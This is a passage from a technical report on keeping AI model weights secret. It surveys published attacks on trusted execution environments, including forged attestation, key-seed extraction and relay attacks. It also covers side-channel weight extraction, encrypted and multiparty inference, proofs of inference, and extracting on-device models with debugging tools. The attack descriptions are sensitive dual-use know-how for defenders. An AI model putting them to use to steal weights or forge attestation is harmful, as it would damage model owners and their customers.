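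In the second test, the team forged an attestation. They started a virtual machine containing a backdoor and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false measurement. A TEE.fail attacker forges reports with a stolen key, which Intel could in principle stop trusting. In the DDRop attack, the key never leaves the processor, and genuine hardware signs the false report. The team showed that DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but demonstrated the forged report only on TDX.

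### Attacks that need only software

Someone has to open the server to install an interposer, which a remote hacker can't do. Attacks that run entirely in software are therefore a bigger concern for most owners.

Mior, an attack developed by a team at ETH Zurich, targets AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it, and a security co-processor fills in this table as the server starts. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team redirected the co-processor's writes to a graphics card that the team controlled. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the table, turn on debugging for a confidential virtual machine and read or change that machine's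 memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the harmless software.

The attacker needs a plug-in device, such as a graphics card, and control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. An outside hacker might gain control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS, while a server's operator normally has all three. AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is meant to protect against this kind of attacker. The team tested one processor, a current-generation EPYC 9135, and thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

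Researchers keep finding flaws in the same part of AMD's design. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the ownership table on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, made public in April 2026, misdirected memory traffic during start-up and gave a malicious host full access to protected memory with a 100% success rate. *BreakFAST* (2026) made the security co-processor perform privileged writes for the attacker, and *Staleus* (2026) made it use outdated memory contents. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. A server with every available patch is protected against published attacks, but the record suggests that more will follow.

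All of these breaks affect AMD processors, which is weak evidence that Intel's are safer against software attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites work by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues on attacks that let a host run an Intel TDX virtual machine one step at a time and observe how it uses the processor's cache.

Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks much less data than Mior. A hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By the time it fails, the processor has copied part of the machine's saved state into its cache, and the usual clean-up doesn't happen. The hypervisor can then recover the remaining data by measuring how long certain instructions take. According to *SKYFALL*, the processor chooses where to look in its cache using a short code derived from the memory address, and an attacker can pick one of their own addresses that has the same code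 as a protected address.

The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way from a test machine whose operating system it had altered to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would need another way to stop the machine at that point. Such a slow leak would be a poor way to copy a 2-gigabyte fraud model, but an attacker who already had the encrypted file would need only the 32-byte data key.

AMD's listed fixes include new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode (the processor's internal instructions) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. AMD also planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, which customers have to get as a BIOS update from their server maker. The attacks became public in the second week of November, so some servers probably still lacked part of the fix when anyone could read how Mior worked. For StackWarp, another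 software attack, AMD released the main updates in July and October 2025, before The Hacker News (2026) reported the attack in January.

### When a report of being patched can't be trusted

An owner can normally enforce patching through the key service, because an attestation report includes the version of the server's firmware. AMD designed its keys so that a server running old firmware couldn't pretend to be up to date. In simplified form:

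seed for version n = root seed, hashed (255 − n) times

A chip running version 20 gets a seed that has been hashed 235 times. Hashing it once more gives the seed for version 19, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore can't sign reports as if he were running the new version, unless he obtains the root seed.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used a software-only attack to recover the seed stored in the fuses of EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They reinstalled outdated firmware and used a flaw that AMD had mentioned without details in 2021 to run their own code on the security co-processor. AMD had blocked that code from reading the fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them, and write access was enough to recover the seed.

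Anyone who extracts the secret seed from an AMD Milan processor can forge that chip's attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. A later patch can't make the seed secret again. Model owners are probably safest configuring their key service to reject Milan processors. Otherwise an attacker could buy a used Milan server, extract its seed at home and impersonate a fully patched AMD machine.

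### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An accurate attestation report can still mislead its recipient if the recipient is connected to a different machine from the one the report describes. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by combining attestation with TLS, the standard method for encrypting internet connections. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

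In a relay attack, the client checks a report from a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Suppose a bank sends customers' records to a fraud-scoring service that runs in a trusted execution environment. The bank verifies that the measurement in the report is correct, then sends the records to an attacker's computer that only passed the report along. If the bank were sending a model's data key instead of customer records, the attacker would get the model.

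The flaw arises because the protocol establishes what software is running but not where. It affected Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, and its vulnerability entry has a high severity rating. The key-release method described earlier gives some protection, since the key service encrypts the data key with a public key taken from the report. But this helps only while the matching private key stays inside the TEE, and several of the attacks above can extract secrets from TEEs. The Internet Engineering Task Force group writing a standard for this is now adding formal verification, in which software checks mathematically that a protocol has the properties its designers want.

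### Leaks that reveal the model itself

Some attacks use side channels to learn about the model without recovering the keys. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that a model is a harder target than a short cryptographic key, because a neural network can have billions of weights that leak to different degrees. The amount recovered therefore varies greatly.

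| Attack | Target | Access needed | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrEEStealer | Decision trees in Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Control of the host's software, plus the right to send queries | Whole trees |
| HyperTheft | Neural networks in AMD SEV | A view of encrypted memory | Substitute weights with 77% to 97% accuracy |
| Kraken, close range | Small image network on an NVIDIA Jetson, no TEE | A probe at the chip and control of the inputs | All 288 weights of one layer |
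| Kraken, one metre away | Llama 3.2 1B on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, no TEE | An antenna and knowledge of neighbouring weights | One of three targeted weights |

TrEEStealer (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying of these for the bank. At every branch of a decision tree, the processor executes different instructions depending on whether the payment goes left or right. The attack observes those choices from outside the TEE. On Intel chips it reads the processor's record of its last 194 taken branches, and on AMD chips it runs the virtual machine one step at a time.

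The attacker submits a payment, sees which path it took through the tree, changes one feature and tries again. If a threshold lies somewhere between €0 and €1,000, halving the range each time finds it to the nearest euro in about ten queries. The attack needs only the final answer and a rough idea of each feature's range, not the confidence scores that many earlier methods require. It recovers every feature and threshold in the tree, and the order of the branches. Three common software libraries, OpenCV, mlpack and emlearn, were vulnerable.

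The bank could fix this in its own software by writing the tree so that every payment triggers the same instructions and memory accesses, whatever the outcome. The extra calculation might be acceptable because decision trees need so little.

Neural networks are less exposed to this attack because they carry out the same multiplications for every input. But in several popular machine-learning frameworks, the activation functions, which are simple calculations applied between a network's layers, access memory in a pattern that depends on the input. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) exploited this to recover weights from SGX. The paper recommends vetting machine-learning software for such leaks as strictly as developers vet cryptographic libraries.

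HyperTheft also exploits the repeating patterns of deterministic encryption. As a network runs, it writes intermediate results to the same addresses many times, and an observer can see when two successive values at an address match. Yuan and colleagues trained a second neural network to turn a log of these matches into weights for a substitute model. For a yes-or-no task such as fraud detection, the log of a single run is enough. The attacker needs to know only the general type of input and task, and doesn't have to query the model or know its structure.

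The substitute does the same job as the original but isn't a copy of it. The team generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, with test accuracies between 77% and 97%. A model at the lower end of that range might be worthless to a rival bank, since random guessing gets half of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions right, but it could still help a fraudster plan payments. The researchers also used the stolen weights to choose which bits to flip to wreck the original model. AMD's ciphertext hiding should block the version of this attack that works through the hypervisor, but an interposer would let the attacker see the ciphertext again.

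A GPU emits weak electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is processing. A TEE doesn't block these signals, because the GPU has to work with unencrypted weights. An attacker can guess values for a weight, predict the signal each would cause with various inputs, and check which guess best matches recordings of the GPU. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network this way, using a probe placed at the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The attack took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight, compared with millions for the previous method.

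Their long-range results were much more limited. They placed an antenna one metre from a gaming GPU, with a sheet of glass in between, and targeted three weights of a billion-parameter language model, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. That left 5,106 possible values per weight. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Without the assumption, each weight could take up to about 18 trillion (2⁴⁴) guesses. The researchers describe the long-range attack as not yet practical, and metal shielding would prevent it.

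The short-range method could become a problem sooner for companies that adapt an open model. They often train only a small set of added weights and leave the public ones unchanged, so an attacker needs to recover only the additions. The attacker would still have to choose convenient inputs for a language model on a large GPU, which is much harder than it was on the Jetson. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a data-centre GPU in confidential mode.

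### Do physical attacks count?

AMD and Intel both treat interposer attacks as outside the protection their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of the company's Xeon server processors as affected and leaves its earlier position unchanged. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its confidential-computing design.

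The vendors have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. They designed these processors for data centres with guards and locked racks, where few people can touch the hardware. Stronger encryption also reduces speed and uses more memory, and most customers might not want that trade-off for protection against someone tampering with the hardware. AMD published its exclusion in a technical paper years before TEE.fail, so a careful buyer could have known about it.

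De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the hardware. Their attack needs only one brief visit to the machine, and the rest happens in software. They suggest that a rogue technician could install the device, somebody could plant it during shipping, or a government could compel access. Processor makers rely on the operator for physical security, but Chuang and colleagues found that many of the services they examined use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Anyone can join some blockchain networks with a server at home, provided that it presents a valid attestation.

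The researchers have the better argument if the operator is the main suspect, as when an AI company installs its model in a bank's data centre, because excluding physical attacks then ignores the most obvious attacker. The exclusion matters much less for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries mainly about hackers and careless administrators.

Guarding one's own servers doesn't fully protect against TEE.fail. An attacker can extract an attestation key from a server he bought himself, then use it to request the data keys for models that normally run elsewhere. Even if the model owner's data centre is perfectly secure, the key service will send him those keys unless it checks which machine sent the request.

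### Which attackers a TEE still stops

The table returns to the attackers from the start and considers only the model in use. It assumes a server with current patches.

| Attacker | Does a TEE keep the weights secret? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Usually, even if they take over the host | Undiscovered flaws, and model code that leaks through side channels |
| Insider | Usually, if the job gives access only to the host | Who can change the key service, and who can enter the server room |
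| Operator of a rented server | From remote administrators, usually. From staff who can open the server, no | Guarded racks and a list of approved machines |
| Owner of a machine that holds the model | No, if they are willing to tamper with it | Someone other than the machine's owner has to guard it |
| Paying customer | Makes no difference, as they see only answers | Limits on queries and answers |
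| State intelligence service | Not reliably | Control of the supply chain and the building |

A TEE is therefore still worth having against the first two attackers. Anybody with administrator rights on the host can copy unprotected weights with ordinary tools, but a TEE means a hacker also needs a suitable flaw in that processor, and often control of the BIOS. Patching matters most here because it blocks the published software attacks. The key service can help by refusing servers with outdated firmware, except on Milan, where the reported version number doesn't prove which firmware is running.

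Patches don't stop an interposer, so owners have to control who can physically reach the machine. Chuang and colleagues noticed that several services responded to TEE.fail by checking whether a server is in a known cloud data centre. A stricter approach is to list the individual processors that may receive secrets. Either check would defeat an attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server, since that server wouldn't be in an approved place or on the list. Both would also make relaying harder if they cover the machine at the other end of the connection as well as the one that produced the report.

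Neither check detects tampering with an approved machine. For the bank to run the model, the AI company has to put the bank's servers on its list, and the bank can then fit a $159 device to one of them. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a server should vouch for it, which works well if that organisation is a cloud company with a reputation to lose and no interest in the model, but badly if it is the suspected thief. In that case, the AI company would do better to keep the servers in a building run by a third party that both sides trust, or to keep its most valuable models off customers' premises.

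## Can a model run on encrypted numbers?

A TEE decrypts the weights inside protected hardware, so an attacker who breaks the hardware can read them. Two cryptographic methods avoid decrypting anything on the server. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate directly on encrypted numbers, while secure multiparty computation splits every number among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Researchers have run language models with billions of parameters using each method, but at best about a thousand times more slowly than usual, and most of their systems hide the customer's data rather than the model. Zero-knowledge proofs let a customer check that nobody has swapped or altered the model, but they hide nothing from the server.

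### One encrypted dot product

Suppose a fraud model multiplies two features, 4 and 3, by the weights 5 and 2 and adds the products to get 26. This is a dot product, the basic operation of a neural network. A customer wants the server to compute it without seeing the features.

In a toy version of the encryption, the customer picks a secret key s = 37 and keeps only remainders after dividing by 10,000. To encrypt a number m, the customer chooses a random number a and a small error e, and calculates:

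b = a × s + 100 × m + e

The encrypted number is the pair (a, b). With a = 812 and e = 1, the feature 4 becomes (812, 445). With a = 259 and e = 2, the feature 3 becomes (259, 9885). The server multiplies the first pair by 5 and the second by 2, then adds them to get (4578, 1995). This computes the dot product in encrypted form, without the server learning either feature. The customer subtracts 4578 × 37 from 1995, which leaves a remainder of 2609. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 26.

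The errors protect the key, because without them anyone who knew one feature and its encrypted form could usually solve for s. But the errors grow with every calculation. Here they started at 1 and 2 and reached 9. If they had reached 50, the customer would have got 27 instead of 26. An attacker could find this toy key by trying all 10,000 possibilities, so real systems use keys made of thousands of numbers.

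Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder than multiplying an encrypted number by a known weight. The two scaling factors of 100 are also multiplied together, so the result is scaled by 10,000 and needs much more room. CKKS, the scheme used by most of the language-model systems discussed here, scales the result back down after a multiplication. Each time, it also shrinks the modulus, which was 10,000 in the example. After enough multiplications in a row, the modulus is too small to continue.

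Bootstrapping restores room for more multiplications on an encrypted number. The server runs the decryption calculation on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key, and obtains a new encryption of the same number. This adds a little error and takes a lot of computation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an H100, and a language model needs many bootstraps in every layer.

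CKKS recovers some speed by packing many numbers into one ciphertext (an encrypted block). With the settings used in *Cachemir* (2026), one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, and a single operation acts on all of them.

### Why softmax needs a substitute

CKKS can only add, multiply and move numbers within a ciphertext. Language models also use softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that sum to one. Softmax requires exponentials and a division, so engineers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

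A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range. The approximation eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gives 2.67 at x = 1, close to the true 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 when the true value is 148. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, meaning one with higher powers of x, and therefore more multiplications and more bootstrapping. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs a Llama 3 language model on encrypted prompts. They give a bound on the required degree that rises in proportion to the width of the range.

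Language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces the range of values by putting a fixed public token at the start of every prompt, which absorbs one kind of extreme value, and by rotating the model's internal coordinates to spread the other large values over many positions. The owner can build the rotation into the weights beforehand, so it adds no encrypted computation.

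The bank's decision trees compare features with thresholds, and no low-degree polynomial closely matches the sudden jump at the threshold. So schemes such as TFHE, which can apply a lookup table to an encrypted number, suit trees better than CKKS does.

### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multiparty computation splits numbers into random-looking shares instead of using this kind of encrypted arithmetic. Suppose two servers, A and B, must multiply a weight of 7 by a feature of 4, keeping only remainders after dividing by 100. The model's owner splits the weight into two shares, 62 and 45, which add up to 107, leaving a remainder of 7. The customer splits the feature into 81 and 23 in the same way.

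Each server can add shares on its own, but multiplying them requires help. Before the calculation, a helper picks two random numbers, a and b, computes their product c, and splits all three numbers, known as a Beaver triple, between the servers.

| Number | True value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Feature x | 4 | 81 | 23 |
| a | 13 | 50 | 63 |
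| b | 6 | 92 | 14 |
| c = a × b | 78 | 31 | 47 |

The servers then proceed as follows:

1. Each subtracts its share of a from its share of w. A gets 12 and B gets 82. They exchange these and add them to get d = 94, which is w − a.
2. They do the same with x and b. A gets 89 and B gets 9, so e = 98, which is x − b.
3. A computes its share of c + d × b + e × a, adds d × e, and gets 91. B computes its share without the last term and gets 37.
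4. Whoever is entitled to the result adds 91 and 37, gets 128 and keeps the remainder, 28.

The method works because w × x = (a + d) × (b + e), and multiplying that out gives the four terms in step 3. Each server sees only random-looking shares plus d and e, which don't reveal the weight or the feature because neither server knows a or b. If the servers pool their shares, they can read everything. A helper that colludes with either server can too, because the helper knows a and b. The servers must use a new triple for each multiplication, because using the same a for two weights would reveal the difference between them.

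*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes how systems prepare this randomness in advance, so the customer doesn't have to wait for most of the heavy cryptography. Published speeds therefore often leave out the preparation time.

Most of the remaining overhead is communication, since each multiplication requires an exchange and functions such as softmax require many. *FuseFSS* (2026) models a local network with a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second and a delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and a wide-area network with 400 megabytes per second and 4 milliseconds. Sending 10 gigabytes in 1,000 rounds would take about 10.5 seconds on the first network and 29 on the second.

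### Who is kept from seeing what

In the dot product above, the server knew the weights 5 and 2. Most published systems work this way. Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the weights and treat them as public information. *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (2026) encrypts the pictures but leaves the network's weights readable. Such a system would not hide a bank's model from the operator of a rented server.

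| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption with readable weights | Owner and server | Customer |
| Homomorphic encryption of both, under the owner's key | Owner | Customer, and the owner if it obtains the ciphertexts |
| Multiparty computation between owner and customer | Owner | Customer |
| Multiparty computation between two hired servers | Owner, or both servers if they collude | Customer, or both servers if they collude |
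| Zero-knowledge proof | Owner and server | Customer and server |

Encrypting the weights as well would hide them from the server, but every product would then multiply two encrypted numbers, which requires an extra step called key switching. Encryption would also enlarge a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, because each number in a ciphertext occupies about 880 bytes at *Cachemir*'s full settings. A smaller modulus would reduce this, but the weights would still take up far more space than they do unencrypted.

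The answer also comes out encrypted. If an AI company installed an encrypted model on a bank's servers, the bank would have to send every result back to the company to be decrypted. A dishonest bank could send some of the encrypted weights as if they were an answer, so the company would need a way to check what it was decrypting. Running the hidden model and reading its answers without the company's help would require cryptographic program obfuscation, which is even further from practical use.

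Splitting the weights between two servers avoids the decryption problem, but the owner has to find two operators who will not collude. Two cloud companies in different countries might qualify, but not two machines in the bank's own data centre.

Some designs speed up homomorphic encryption by letting the customer decrypt intermediate results, apply a function that is difficult to compute on encrypted data, and encrypt the output again, but this can expose the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) uses this approach and warns that an attacker could recover the weights one segment at a time by ordinary regression, which is much easier than working backwards through the whole model. Processing one encrypted example also took 1.86 hours on an A100-class GPU.

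Even a system that hides the weights perfectly gives customers readable answers, which they can use to train a copy.

### How fast the language-model systems are

Most recent systems use Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, as a benchmark. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read that much from its memory, so an unencrypted pass over a short prompt takes at least that long. The minimum on an A100 is about 8 milliseconds. The table uses these minimum times to calculate the slowdowns for Llama-3-8B, so the true ratios are probably somewhat lower. For BERT-Base, an older and much smaller model for tasks such as classifying text, the table uses the 4.5 milliseconds that *EncFormer* (2026) reports for an unencrypted run on an A100.

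| System | Task | Hardware | Time | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s | 76,000 times |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | 20,000 times |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | 5,000 times, with eight times the hardware |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B generates one token | 1 A100 | Under 100 s | Up to 13,000 times |
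| You and colleagues | BERT-Base reads one text | 1 A100 | 24.6 s | 5,500 times |

All of these systems use homomorphic encryption. At *Cachemir*'s speed, a 100-token answer could take nearly three hours. An ordinary server also handles many customers at once, so encryption increases the cost per customer by a larger factor than it increases the response time.

The systems are improving quickly. *Cerium* (2025) cut the time to run BERT-Base on one A100 from 602 seconds to 66, and You and colleagues have since reached 24.6 seconds. Adding GPUs gives a less than proportional speedup because softmax and similar steps need several bootstraps in a row. With eight H100s, You and colleagues got less than four times the speed of one.

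Long prompts remain a problem. Park and colleagues run Llama-2-7B, an earlier model, on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, but encrypt only the last 128 tokens. This could suit a service that combines long public instructions with a short private question, but not a bank that wants to submit a long confidential contract.

Multiparty computation is faster in some settings but sends far more data. Sigma, the 2024 system that *FuseFSS* uses as its baseline, ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 44 seconds on two servers, not counting preparation. PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, sent about 1.8 gigabytes to produce one token from LLaMA-7B after an eight-token prompt. *EncFormer* combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption and estimates that its system runs about 30,000 times slower than unprotected inference. It sends less data than earlier combined systems, about 30 times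 less than one called BOLT.

Each additional party slows the calculation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks took less than a second with two parties and several seconds with five, excluding network delays.

Accuracy is a smaller problem than speed. *MOAI* (2026) found that errors from the encryption had a negligible effect on Llama-3-8B's accuracy. *EncFormer* measured a loss of 0.25% to 0.35% from running its model under encryption, and attributes the rest of the loss to the simpler functions that replaced the model's original ones. Buyers should therefore compare an encrypted system with the original model, because a comparison with a version that already has the simpler functions would miss most of the loss.

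### Proving that the right model answered

Encryption does not show that the server ran the right model. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller one, or an intruder could edit the weights in memory. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

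The commitment is a short fingerprint of the weights, similar to a hash, which the provider publishes in advance. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that running the committed weights on the customer's input produces that answer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The customer can catch a wrong result with a random test that takes less computation than repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a provider multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The customer picks random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies the reported matrix by the vector (1, 3) to get (85, 196). Multiplying the second matrix by the same vector gives (23, 31), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (85, 193). The two answers differ,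 so the reported matrix is wrong.

For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this test takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which works without the customer seeing the matrices. For functions such as softmax, the provider proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that one H100 takes 223 seconds to produce proofs for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, or about 9 seconds per prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary prompt processing. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer. An optional setting checks every token, but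 against a looser standard.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole response, including when the model stopped and how it chose each token. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, a 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 server GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof takes 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and an observer could reconstruct all the weights from about 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

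Both systems are much faster than earlier ones. *DiFR* (2025) cites proving times of 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and 803 seconds per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model with an earlier system, zkLLM. After adjusting for model size and the number of tokens, FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from newer hardware. On ordinary processors, proofs are slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

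Further progress may depend on memory as much as speed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that memory capacity limits what a system can prove before data movement limits its speed.

### The mismatch with real servers

A proof has to describe an exact calculation, but GPUs round their results slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. To prove its answers, a provider has to serve that version, which does not behave exactly like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher.

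Song's *FlashProve-Next* instead checks a random sample of the calculations the ordinary server performed and allows for rounding. This lets a provider keep its existing software, but the guarantee is weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work in each category and still pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would corrupt more than half and fail. One proof, for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

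Other sampled checks are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of Llama-2-7B. The method relies on an assumption about how internal values differ between models. Its proofs may also have to include some of the weights, which makes it a poor fit for a secret model.

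A proof, like a signature, doesn't show whether the original model was sound. But it would detect changes an intruder makes to the weights in memory after loading, which a signature check would miss.

### Where these methods are practical

Homomorphic encryption is practical for small calculations on private data. Apple has used it since 2024 to match parts of users' photos against a database of landmarks without seeing the photos. A bank could offer a simple scoring model to other institutions that are not allowed to share their customers' records. BERT-Base takes 4.9 seconds under encryption on eight H100s, which is too slow for a card payment but might be acceptable for reviewing a few sensitive documents. Encrypted chat with a large model is not yet practical.

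Multiparty computation suits groups of organisations that distrust each other enough not to collude. For example, three competing banks could jointly score a payment with a small neural network while keeping both the model and their records private. They would need a fast connection and would probably have to accept delays of a second or more.

If a model's weights are public, a customer has less resource-intensive options. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a customer use Llama 2-70B on someone else's server with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. The protocol does not help an owner keep weights secret.

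Among these methods, a TEE is still the only practical choice for an AI company that wants to run a large secret model on someone else's hardware. It lowers throughput by a few percent to a third, while the cryptographic methods multiply running time by a thousand or more.

Zero-knowledge proofs are close to practical for audits. Proving an answer takes 80 times the computation of ordinary inference, so most services can't prove every answer, but proving 1% of them would add about 80% to the total computation. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers. If an auditor picks 100 answers at random after the provider has delivered them, the provider has a 0.6% chance of avoiding detection. The provider must serve the exact version of the model that it can prove, which is less accurate, so the customer has to decide whether being able to audit is worth the lost accuracy.

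## Can obfuscation protect a model on a machine the attacker owns?

Obfuscation can make a stolen model harder to understand, but a thief can still run it unless the copy is missing a part it needs to run. The strongest designs keep that part in a small trusted execution environment (TEE) on the device and use the ordinary processor to compute with disguised weights. This takes far less computation than working on encrypted data, but attackers have broken several of these designs, often by comparing the disguised weights with those of a public model.

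A model may run on a device the customer owns, such as a phone that filters text messages, a car that spots pedestrians or a security camera that recognises faces. This gives quick answers, works without a network and keeps the user's data private, but it also gives every customer a copy of the weights. If the bank built a small fraud model into its phone app, a fraudster could download the app and study the model at home for as long as he liked.

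### How many apps leave their models exposed

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of model protection on phones. The team collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption. The team identified encrypted files by their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary model files usually scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones scored almost exactly 8.

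The team then ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted versions. This worked for 66% of the apps the team analysed, even with deliberately simple methods. Many app makers buy models from the same suppliers, so the 18 distinct models the team recovered affected 347 apps. Some owners had encrypted a model several times, or encrypted the code as well, but the app still had to decrypt everything before it could use the model.

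Standard debugging tools make this kind of theft fairly easy. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how to do it with Frida, a tool that inserts a user's own code into a running program. The thief finds the function that loads the model, which is usually part of open-source software, and uses Frida to save the data that passes through it. SafetyCore, a Google component that checks images on Android phones, didn't require this step because its model could be recovered from the stored files. Apple gives app developers stronger protection. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how Apple's tools combine AES encryption with FairPlay, the company's copy-protection system, and examines how to reach the model at run time with Frida and a debugger.

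In a pilot test for *THEMIS* (2025), the extraction method that Sun and colleagues had used failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some apps had their own decryption functions, so the method searched the wrong part of memory. Other models were recovered without the instructions for preparing their inputs. The researchers then traced which functions each app called when it used its model. Unusual encryption therefore makes more work for a thief, but the decrypted model is still in memory.

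Later surveys have covered more apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of 210,000 Android apps that extracted 48.81% of the models, or 33.83% when counting each distinct model once. It also cites DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 82.73% of 1,511 apps. DeMistify works partly by calling the model through the app's own code, so the thief doesn't have to work out how to prepare the inputs. The studies covered different apps and counted different things, so we can't tell from these percentages whether protection has improved since 2020.

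The newest survey, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,137 files from models that Apple itself puts on its phones, tablets, television boxes and computers, and found readable weights in 368 of them. The total includes copies of the same model for different devices, so these figures do not give the share of distinct models with readable weights. The other 769 files may not be safe either, because the researchers' software detected no encryption it recognised in any of the weight formats. Apple's filter for text messages also came with a settings file that lists the score, 0.85, at which it labels a message promotional. If the bank stored its fraud threshold that way, a fraudster could see exactly how low a payment has to score to avoid being flagged.

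Readable weights can also be easy to change. Agyemang and colleagues overwrote 16 bytes of one model on a virtual iPhone whose built-in restrictions they had removed. This reversed the model's prediction on seven of eight test inputs. None of the software they inspected checked the weights. Apple relies on a seal over the part of the disk that holds system files, which would have blocked this edit on an ordinary phone. Restarting the test device restored the original predictions.

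### Why a disguised copy still works

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with these weights:

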